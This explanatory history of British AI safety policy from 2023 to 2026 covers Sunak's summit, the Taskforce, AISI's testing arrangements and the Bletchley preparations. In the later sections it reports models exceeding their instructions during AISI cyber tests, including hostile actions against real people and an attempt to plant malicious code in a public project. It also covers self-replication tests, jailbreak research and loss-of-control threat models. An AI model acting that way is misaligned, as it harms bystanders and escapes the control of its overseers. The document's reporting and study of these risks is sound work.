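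Sunak's account of the summit fits the other evidence slightly better. The official statement reports that he described Britain as well placed to lead an international discussion, but it does not mention hosting one. This omission is weak evidence, because governments normally sound out their allies before announcing a summit. TIME may also have added some hindsight. It describes Sunak inviting the three men to the summit that Britain was planning for November, but nearly three weeks later he was promising only a summit "later this year". Officials may have been discussing an international meeting since the G7, with Sunak deciding on one after 24 May, which would explain why the accounts differ.

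### Sunak's later work for Anthropic and Microsoft

Sunak's work for Microsoft and Anthropic gives him an interest in how people remember that meeting, particularly since Amodei runs Anthropic. For two years after leaving office, ministers must seek advice on new jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments. Its letter on the Anthropic job, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), describes a paid, part-time role advising the company's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends. Sunak told the committee that he would give the money to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded.

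The committee considered whether the job might be a reward for what he had done in office and thought it was not. It found that he had met Anthropic only once, at the 24 May meeting, apart from large events where he might have come across its staff. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic in particular, and the company approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. But the committee noted that he had been the driving force behind the summit and had introduced policies that might benefit a company like Anthropic. Its members were particularly worried about how his appointment would look while governments were arguing over how to regulate AI. The committee barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, or starting contact with it on the company's behalf, until July 2026, two years after he left office.

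The job Sunak took two years later is a reason for caution about his recollections, because he describes the company heads as responsible people who volunteered bad news about their own products, which flatters an employer. The job cannot explain what he did in 2023, and nobody has produced evidence that he expected it then. Sunak was fairly open about his possible bias on Tools and Weapons, where he joked, "I would say this, wouldn't I?" before praising Anthropic's handling of a newer model.

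However, his account is not especially flattering to him. In TIME's version, Sunak takes control of the conversation and wins concessions from three powerful men. Sunak's former staff might prefer that version, but the magazine identifies its two sources only as people with knowledge of the meeting.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May, six days after the meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as well as Hinton and Bengio. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no leaders from Meta did.

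The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contains no policy. The organisers explained on its web page that they wanted to open up discussion of the most severe risks and show how many experts took them seriously. Keeping the statement vague helped. One reader observed on the forum LessWrong, under the launch post *Statement on AI Extinction*, that every extra claim would have lost some of the signers. Others there saw a drawback. One doubted that the signers all had the same danger in mind, since public debate ranged from deepfakes to engineered diseases. Another pointed out that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, had published something like a retraction, explaining that he had thought about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction". Signers were seriously worried, but they did not necessarily expect AI to kill everyone.

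According to TIME, Sunak asked about the statement on 24 May, but it had not yet been released. He cannot have meant the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, because none of the three company heads had signed it. TIME also mentions the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which comes from the May statement.

Signatures must have been coming in before the statement was released on 30 May. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 that day, and reported that the organisers had first shared the text with a few experts, including Hinton. The Center for AI Safety had confirmed signers by email or through personal contact, which takes time with several hundred people. A LessWrong reader complained that the published list had stopped growing at least a day before the announcement, though one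 of the organisers replied that the team was adding names as fast as it could check them. This evidence suggests that the list was largely in place by 29 May, but it doesn't show when Altman, Hassabis or Amodei signed.

The TIME account is therefore possible, but the evidence does not settle whether it is correct. The three could have signed by 24 May, or at least been considering it, and one of Sunak's advisers could have seen the text. If so, someone involved with the statement shared it with Number 10 before the public knew it existed, and the prime minister's office was already close to the people organising the warning. TIME's sources, speaking some 18 months later, may instead have conflated a meeting and a news story that were less than a week apart.

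The statement did not change policy at once. After reading it, Hayward (2023) still described the British government in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* as "keenly light touch" and wary of both new statutory rules and a new regulator.

### Washington and London Tech Week

Sunak announced the summit on a visit to Washington on 7 and 8 June, two weeks after the meeting in Downing Street. He later recalled on the podcast *Tools and Weapons* that his officials had been nervous about organising a global summit in six months on a subject that had never had one. He compared them to the civil servants in the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, who call an idea "brave" when they think it reckless. He said President Biden was more encouraging, telling him that Britain was a great place to hold the summit and promising to send the vice-president.

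Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, was much less impressed. He thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action, and that the attempt to persuade Biden to give Britain a leading role had met with limited success. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Biden did support Sunak's plan to host a meeting. Sunak also wanted Britain to become the hub for global rules on AI, but backing that would have meant letting another country lead in regulating companies that were mostly American.

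Sunak still wanted Britain to have a central role in global AI regulation. Before his speech at London Tech Week on 12 June, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he was positioning Britain as a possible home for a global regulator. Sunak (2023) asked for slightly less in *PM London Tech Week speech*. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, but he did not name a regulator or promise a law.

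Most of the speech was an ordinary pitch to investors, covering tax, visas, stock market listings and a new bank for technology firms. Then Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about dangers to people's values and freedoms, and about "the most extreme risks of all". He set out a three-part plan of safety research at home, cooperation abroad and the use of AI in public services. The summit was part of the cooperation abroad, and he compared it to the annual UN climate conferences.

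The important announcement, made under the heading of research, was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. According to TIME, Sunak had won this promise on 24 May, and his staff had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. A small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the promise meant.

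Sunak also gave the £100 million a new purpose. In April it was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, as ministers had approved. In June he cited the same sum, with no new money added, as proof that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He could change the purpose without asking Parliament.

On 18 June Sunak named Hogarth, who wanted to slow down the most advanced AI companies, as the Taskforce's chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak said that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI developed safely. When he launched the Taskforce eight weeks earlier, he had talked mainly about growth.

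### What the meeting changed

Most of the means for acting on AI risk were in place before the 24 May meeting and cannot have resulted from it. By then the government had created the Taskforce, given it £100 million and a direct line to the prime minister, and brought in Clifford to advise on it. Officials had included existential risk in the white paper, and Sunak had promised guardrails.

The summit announcement, the public promise of access to models, the new description of the £100 million and Hogarth's appointment all came after the meeting on 24 May. The promise of access has the clearest link to the meeting, since only the companies could give it and their heads attended. The meeting's influence on the other three is hard to separate from that of the extinction statement, which came out halfway between the meeting and the announcement in Washington and made the same warning far more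 publicly. If Sunak did propose the summit on 25 May, the published statement cannot have given him the idea, though it must have made it easier to win support for it.

Sunak used the Taskforce to apply a ready solution to a new problem, as Blair's institute did with its proposed laboratory, much as Kingdon would expect. If Sunak's memory is right, the summit fits Kingdon's theory less well, because he had thought about the proposal for only one night and specialists had not spent years refining it. He risked little by acting hastily, since in June the summit had no date or guest list and committed him to very little.

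### California and Brexit

People often explain Sunak's interest in AI by his time in California. He took a business degree at Stanford, and told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments that he had spent 14 years in finance, partly investing in technology companies. As chancellor under Johnson, he said in *Chancellor’s opening address to London Tech Week* that living, studying and working in California had "left a lasting mark" on him, and praised its "adventurous, optimistic, and forward-thinking" culture.

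This explains why he was comfortable with people like Altman and took them seriously, but not why he worried about catastrophe, since he admired California for its willingness to take risks. He mentioned those years on Tools and Weapons when explaining that he had wanted Britain to be well positioned for AI. At London Tech Week he recalled that as chancellor he had doubled the number of AI scholarships because he saw the technology's potential. He publicly expressed concern about extreme risks only in May and June 2023, when he had already been enthusiastic about AI for several years.

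Donelan expressed the hope for a British role after Brexit most clearly in the white paper, where she wrote that Britain, having left the European Union, was free to choose rules that would make it an "AI superpower". The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, a long and detailed law on which Britain no longer had a vote. Sunak did not mention Brexit in the June speech, but he described Britain as the best place in Europe to raise capital and asked companies to choose it because its government understood them. In the podcast he more bluntly contrasted his approach with the EU's "multi-hundred page, top-down" approach.

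Focusing on safety let Sunak seek a leading role for Britain without it having the biggest companies or market. It also fitted his enthusiasm for the industry, as long as leading meant research, testing and meetings. Sanchez-Graells doubted that other countries would want to adopt the British model of regulation, which in June 2023 was still the one in the March white paper, with five principles and no new law.

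## Building the Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute on voluntary access

Ian Hogarth took charge of the Taskforce in June 2023 with £100 million and almost no staff. DSIT, which housed the Taskforce, had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate in April to join. Within twenty weeks the unit had a research team, eleven partner organisations and a permanent successor, but it still had no legal right to access any model.

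### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Hogarth's unit was named after the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Covid vaccines for Britain in 2020 before anyone knew which would work. Blair and Hague had attributed that taskforce's success to exemption from normal procedures, but Hogarth's unit got few exemptions. It said that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The Treasury controlled its spending as it did that of other government units, DSIT's permanent secretary (the department's top civil servant) was responsible for the money, and DSIT ministers answered for the unit in Parliament.

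The Taskforce copied the Vaccine Taskforce's direct access to the prime minister. Like Kate Bingham, who had chaired the earlier body, Hogarth was an investor from outside government, and he reported jointly to Sunak and the secretary of state at DSIT. This access soon proved useful when Sunak gave up one of his own senior officials, Oliver Ilott, to be the Taskforce's director. Ilott had run the domestic side of the prime minister's private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Ilott knew how to get things done in Whitehall, while Hogarth joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service".

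The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce is weaker on bargaining power. That taskforce had a large budget, and drug companies wanted its orders. In April 2023, ministers intended the £100 million partly for buying AI for public services, so the new unit would have been a customer too. After Sunak turned it towards safety, it needed the companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, and it had much less to offer them in return.

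Matt Clifford, who had advised on the Taskforce from April, became vice-chair of its advisory board. By September he was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, while still chairing ARIA, the research funder. Like ARIA, the Taskforce recruited people first and set its programme afterwards. Hiring was already well under way when David Krueger, a Cambridge machine learning researcher, joined to help work out what the unit should study. Clifford may have brought this approach with him, but neither of the Taskforce's progress reports credits him with any particular feature of its design. The approach also matches the lesson James Phillips had drawn from the row over Covid testing.

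Hogarth's investments in dozens of AI companies gave him an obvious conflict of interest, since he would be negotiating with some of the most valuable firms in the industry. The first progress report addresses this in one sentence, saying that all appointments will follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts. It does not list his holdings or explain what he did with them.

### Hiring against the companies

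Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay for machine learning specialists had risen sharply, and the best-known laboratories also offered prestige and the chance to learn from colleagues. In the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 30 October, he admitted that the Taskforce could not compete on pay and said it would compete on "mission" instead.

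The Taskforce also made it easy to join. It invited researchers to apply through an online expression of interest and let them keep their other jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit working on public involvement in technology, came on secondment. Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she had led work on AGI governance, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had run a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, came to work on social harms. On a trip to California, Hogarth learned that researchers there had been privately urging their contacts to apply. Recruiting through personal networks is quick, but it favours people who already know one another and tend to see the risks in the same way.

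| | 7 September 2023 | 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the unit, by its own count | 11 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Researchers' combined experience of frontier AI | Over 50 years | 150 years |
| Partner organisations | Four, plus work with two others | 11 |
| Computing | Infrastructure shared with 10DS | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for Bristol |
| Companies' models | "Deep model access" promised | Still working with companies to secure access |

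Hogarth chose a strange measure of progress, the combined years of experience of the Taskforce's researchers. One professor with 15 years in the field counts as much as five recent graduates with three years each, so the total doesn't show how many people worked there, and neither report gives the size of the research team. Hogarth also had good reason to pick a flattering number, since both reports asked readers to apply for jobs and he compared the reports to the updates that start-ups send to investors. Still, the growth was real, because a department that had employed one specialist in the spring could name several researchers by the autumn whom the companies would have liked to hire.

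The partners supplied skills that the Taskforce lacked. ARC Evals had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyberattacks, and Apollo Research worked on models that might deceive the people supervising them. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in May, helped the Taskforce reach other scientists.

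Hogarth first turned to 10DS, the data team in Number 10, for computing power. By October, the Taskforce had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol plan a much bigger resource, Isambard-AI, which would have thousands of specialised AI chips. The university had not yet built it, so the Taskforce could not use it for tests that autumn.

Three of the seven advisory board members announced in September worked on national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two more, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI working on how to make language models do what people intend. The other two were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.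 The board was well suited to judging whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, but less suited to judging whether one would treat job applicants unfairly.

### The request for model weights

TIME explained that the "early or priority access" Sunak had announced in June could take several forms. The companies might hand over their model weights, the numbers learned during training that make up a model. They might install models on secure government computers, where officials could ask about classified subjects. Or they might only provide a link to a model running on their own machines, where their employees could in principle read every question.

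In the weeks after the announcement, British officials asked for the models' weights. Testers who have the weights, unlike those who can only converse with a model, can examine the calculations inside it or retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, which shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

The companies refused to hand over the weights, which were their most valuable property. They had spent millions of dollars to stop hostile states from stealing them, and a copy in Whitehall would have been one more to protect. They also expected that if they gave weights to one government, others would demand the same, including undemocratic ones.

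Relations became strained before officials realised that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request for the weights, and some conceded in private that making it had been a mistake. It was certainly a poor way to begin. The Taskforce had few researchers that summer and no supercomputer, so it could not have done much with the weights anyway. But the need for deeper access remains. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME in 2025 that some important experiments were possible only inside the companies, and that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed to.

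The government and the companies still had to settle who could watch the tests. If a company's staff could read the government's questions, they could train the next model to answer them well without making it any safer. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models.

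To test for knowledge too dangerous to mention, the testers used harmless substitutes. Irving gave the example that a model that can give expert help with experiments on a harmless virus can probably do the same for a dangerous one. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model knows but a worse way to measure its safeguards, since a well-designed model should answer the harmless question and refuse the dangerous one.

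The progress reports suggest that the talks took months. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had committed to deep access. On 30 October, more than four months after Sunak's speech, he wrote that the Taskforce had been working with them "to secure" it, and he mentioned no completed test of an unreleased model. The promise did not pass automatically to AISI, the Taskforce's successor. In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would seek the same access for the institute.

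### Why both sides accepted the compromise

The arrangement placed little burden on the companies and was easy for them to reverse. They kept their weights and the final decision on every release, and they could withdraw access without breaking any law. They got free testing from people who knew things about weapons that a private company could not. The companies could also tell critics that somebody outside the industry was checking their work. Hogarth made the same argument for the Taskforce, saying that without a neutral tester, companies would be "marking their own homework".

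Officials got tests within months, while an Act would have taken much longer. They had also learned how little power they had. According to TIME, they concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered far more than winning an argument that might lose them all access. They were probably right at the time, because Britain could hardly threaten to shut out OpenAI's products while Sunak was inviting its head to a summit and asking technology firms to invest.

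However, the agreement required a lot of trust, because an outside tester cannot easily check that a company has switched off its logs. Irving also admitted that preserving good relations was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be careful about criticising it, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

### From Taskforce to institute

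Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, and he launched it on 2 November, the last day of the summit. Hogarth stayed on as chair, the advisory board remained, and the Taskforce's research team became the core of the institute.

The unit lost what was left of its original purpose when it was renamed. The founding paper left the work on British AI and on public services with policy staff in DSIT and gave AISI only the safety research and testing. It also gave AISI an unusual mission, "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI could achieve that by warning people in time, even if it prevented nothing.

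Ministers promised to fund AISI at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. AISI would have priority on the new public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI and Dawn in Cambridge. Its first job was to set up ways to test the powerful models expected in 2024 before they were released.

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes praise for AISI from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies. They looked forward to working with it, but none said which models it would get to test or when. That afternoon, the companies and governments at Bletchley Park reached a broader understanding on testing, which also had no legal force.

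Ministers intended AISI to be permanent, but no Act had created it, so later governments could reshape it as freely as Sunak had. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In July 2026 Burnham's government announced its move to the Cabinet Office, though AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT that December. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in Number 10, now runs it.

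### AISI's tests from 2023 to 2025

*Our First Year*, a review by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that AISI examined 16 models in its first year. Most were probably already on sale. TIME identified at least three frontier models that AISI had tested before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sunak's speech might have led a listener to expect much more testing before release, though each of the three companies had given the government early access at least once.

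Ilott and Leung described three ways of testing. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to give a quick idea of what it can do. In "red-teaming", specialists in a particular threat try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies work like medical trials. Some volunteers, perhaps complete beginners, attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and researchers measure how much difference it makes. These studies come closest to measuring real danger, because a model may answer many questions correctly and still be little use to an amateur.

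By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an article from techUK, the technology industry's trade body. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on tests of skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. These were controlled tests of separate skills, so the result does not mean that a model could escape from a company's servers. But researchers could now measure a danger that many people had dismissed as science fiction in 2023.

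AISI now has far more resources than the Taskforce had. On its website, AISI puts its funding at £66 million a financial year, or about as much in eighteen months as ministers first gave the whole Taskforce. It also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls AISI's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. Part of AISI's work no longer depends on private access. It has published Inspect, its software for running tests, which other governments and some AI companies now use.

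### Mythos and an accident during testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says AISI had early access. AISI had run the same kinds of cyber test on models since 2023, so unlike an outsider relying on Anthropic's announcement, it could compare the new model with older ones.

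AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* largely confirmed that the model was a big step forward. It was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI cautioned that the result could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had weak security and nobody defending it. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version a month later, which did better and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

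That summer AISI's own tests caused harm outside the laboratory. On 4 August it disclosed that models had taken hostile actions against real people and organisations while attempting a routine cyber exercise. One model had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found 19 such actions, in 10 of the 122 test runs it reviewed, and said it had stopped everything within an hour of the alert. Nearly all the affected runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, its standard practice at the time, and that the usual safeguards were off.

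The accident counts both for and against AISI. It showed models going well beyond their instructions, a failing that matters for loss of control, and AISI published the details even though they were embarrassing. But a government body created to protect the public had exposed bystanders to an experimental system. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. In September it reported on its blog that, in simulations with no real targets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned hostile actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

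### Washington interrupts the arrangement

Until September 2026, the main doubt about voluntary access was whether the companies would keep their promises. The most serious interruption to that access came after the American government got involved.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved American organisations without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the United States had already temporarily stopped foreign users from using two earlier Anthropic models in June.

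The reason became clearer three weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, so the White House may have applied the policy inconsistently, or American agencies may already have finished testing that model. The request became public just after the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood that it covered those models.

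The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American companies could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico article, but for Anthropic's strongest model it had lasted nearly six weeks.

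Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel anyone to share a model and that only legislation could change this. The September episode is a good argument for such a law, but it also shows the law's limits. An Act could punish a company that sold an untested model in Britain, but it could not overrule the White House. If London and Washington gave an American company opposite orders, the company would probably obey Washington and delay its British launch, leaving AISI with a legal right to test a model that was unavailable in Britain.

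### The December 2026 results

By November the arrangement was working again, at least for OpenAI. From 10 to 13 November AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI launched the model about a week after testing began. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network for these tests, with good security and no planted weaknesses. The new model broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it finished, and an older OpenAI model failed every time. De Zoete said AISI had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

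These tests answered one of the main doubts about the Mythos results from April, whether a model could break into a network that competent people had secured. Other doubts remained, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

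Testing a model without its safeguards measures what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, but it requires the company's cooperation. In 2023 officials had wanted models' weights partly so they could study the models more deeply than a chat allows. By 2026 companies were allowing some of that deeper study without handing over the weights.

### Whether the tests make products safer

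All this is strong evidence that AISI can find dangers, but there is much less evidence that its findings make products safer. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk when it launched the model in mid-November, and AISI's results, published on 1 December, supported that rating. An independent check on a company's claim is useful, but this one doesn't show that AISI's findings made the model safer.

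The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* maintains that AISI's work with companies strengthens the safeguards in real systems. Kanishka Narayan, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's accounts, write that dozens were found before release. Companies probably did not ignore them all, since a published way round a model's safeguards is embarrassing and often easy to fix. But the number of vulnerabilities found does not show how many the companies fixed, or whether their own staff would have found the same ones.

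AISI's most promising figure comes from its research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did for another released six months earlier. Some safeguards have clearly become much better. AISI may deserve part of the credit, though companies also employ their own testers and had commercial reasons to improve. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so even the better safeguards only slow experts down.

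Better evidence would be cases in which AISI reported a weakness, the company changed the model or delayed its release, and AISI tested it again and published how the results differed. But TIME found in January 2025 that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them. Security is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but a weaker one to withhold whether the company fixed it.

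AISI can also reduce harm without changing a model, by warning the people the model might be used against. After the Mythos tests, it urged organisations to install security updates promptly and control access to their systems. After the December results, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, told organisations to reassess their defences at once. Neither warning needed a company's permission to be useful, but the December one came within two weeks of the launch only because OpenAI had let AISI test the model beforehand.

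## Preparing and holding the Bletchley Park summit, August to November 2023

On 10 August 2023, twelve weeks before the summit opened, the government named its two organisers, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, but could not yet give a date. Clifford already chaired ARIA and advised the Taskforce. Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford University, had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20, the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before a summit. People from the private sector rarely get this kind of diplomatic job, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*.

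The officials who had doubted Sunak's six-month timetable had good reason. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) reported on the day of the appointments that many people feared the summit would not happen on time. It was still unclear who in government was in charge, what the meeting would produce and whether China could attend. By early September the summit was set for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The UK government then published five objectives, and Clifford and Black began formal talks with other countries and some of the AI companies.

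Sunak later said on Tools and Weapons that his team went on a global tour, "visiting every single capital, every single company". He was surely exaggerating, but Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, remembered meeting the team at the company's headquarters in Redmond. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that they had spoken to the White House and the US Commerce Department every week, and then every day (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

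Clifford also told the MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have settled for getting AI safety on to the international agenda. Sunak wanted a set of agreements as well, but admitted that nobody could be sure of them until the guests arrived.

### Why the agenda was frontier AI

Clifford explained the hurry by saying that the next generation of models was due in 2024. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million, and he expected developers to invest 10 to 100 times as much in its successors. He said that more money reliably produced more capable models, but that even their makers could not predict which abilities would appear. He wanted governments to be ready to test the new models before their public release.

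The narrow subject also helped justify holding a separate summit. Governments were already discussing AI in the G7, in the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that grew out of the OECD's work. British officials argued that these forums either concentrated on other questions or consisted of advanced economies, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Nine of the countries at Bletchley Park belonged to none of the three, including China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

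Clifford wanted the few large companies that train models to bear the checks for dangerous abilities, because a small British firm that builds a product on somebody else's model cannot afford to do them. "If you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny," he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. This also had a domestic advantage, since everybody else could carry on under the light-touch approach of the March white paper, which suited a prime minister courting technology investors.

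The agenda grew broader than ministers had planned. By November it included, alongside misuse and loss of control, a session on the risks of building AI into everyday life, such as bias and election interference. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, welcomed the change but thought it had come late. Many other critics still found the summit too narrow.

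### The invitation to China

Sunak said on the Tools and Weapons podcast that it would have been easiest to leave China out, and he thought few people would have objected if he had invited only allies. Britain had quarrelled with Beijing over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and Western governments were rethinking their relations with China after Covid disrupted their supply chains.

He decided to invite China because it was the other superpower developing advanced AI and because the dangers would cross borders. He also supposed that a Chinese leader would share many of his worries. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that excluding China would do nothing to slow its development of AI, though he accepted that its misuse of surveillance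 technology was horrific.

Sunak discussed the question with President Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. He said he wanted Britain and America to be "aligned", and Martin presumed the Americans had consented. An American boycott would have ruined the summit, since most of the companies were American.

The compromise was to invite China to most of the summit. Its delegates attended all of the first day and the ministerial meetings on the second, while Sunak chaired a separate session for "like-minded" governments and the companies. Some journalists took China's absence from that session as a sign of a late disagreement. Clifford denied this to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and said that the organisers had always planned two tracks.

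Clifford gave MPs two reasons for the separate session. The first was that Chinese and Western companies were in "separate universes", because Chinese companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. This argument is weak for open-source models, which anyone in the world can download. His second, better reason was that testing for the worst dangers is intrusive and depends on long-standing security co-operation, which Britain has with the United States but not with China. Testing whether a model can help with a biological attack, for example, requires knowledge that no government would share with a rival.

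China's presence also affected what the delegates discussed. Frank noted for CSIS that the discussion of cyberattacks seems to have been limited to criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, although many specialists in Washington worried mainly about China. The organisers had worked hard to bring the United States and China to the summit and had little wish to start an argument between them.

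### The October risk papers

The government published its assessment of the risks a week before the summit and a day before Sunak's main speech on the subject. It had three parts: the discussion paper on frontier AI, a report on generative AI up to 2025 that drew partly on intelligence assessments, and a longer-range study by the Government Office for Science. Officials had begun the longer-range study in April, before Sunak met the three company heads, and consulted more than 50 experts for it.

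The most quoted sentence comes from that study, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which said there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it was misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misused or inadequately controlled. The study immediately added that many experts thought this highly unlikely. For it to happen, AI systems would have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

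The finding that nobody could rule out the threat is weaker than it seems, because it gives no probability and a careful official could say the same of many remote disasters. The experts also disagreed about whether the technology would get that far. Their estimates for the arrival of the first artificial general intelligence ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of it possible within five to ten years. The officials warned that many of those predicting it soon had a commercial interest in the prediction. The finding was still a fair argument for more research, and the discussion paper called for little else.

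In that discussion paper the UK government said that, to escape human control, an AI system would need both a tendency to act in ways that reduced that control and the ability to succeed when people tried to stop it. The tendency might come from a malicious user's instructions or from a goal acquired by accident in training. Models already showed early signs of the ability, in their skill at manipulating people and attacking computers, but not enough to pose a significant risk. People could also lose control more gradually, by handing important decisions to AI because it was cheaper and then finding it too costly to take them back. The government called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

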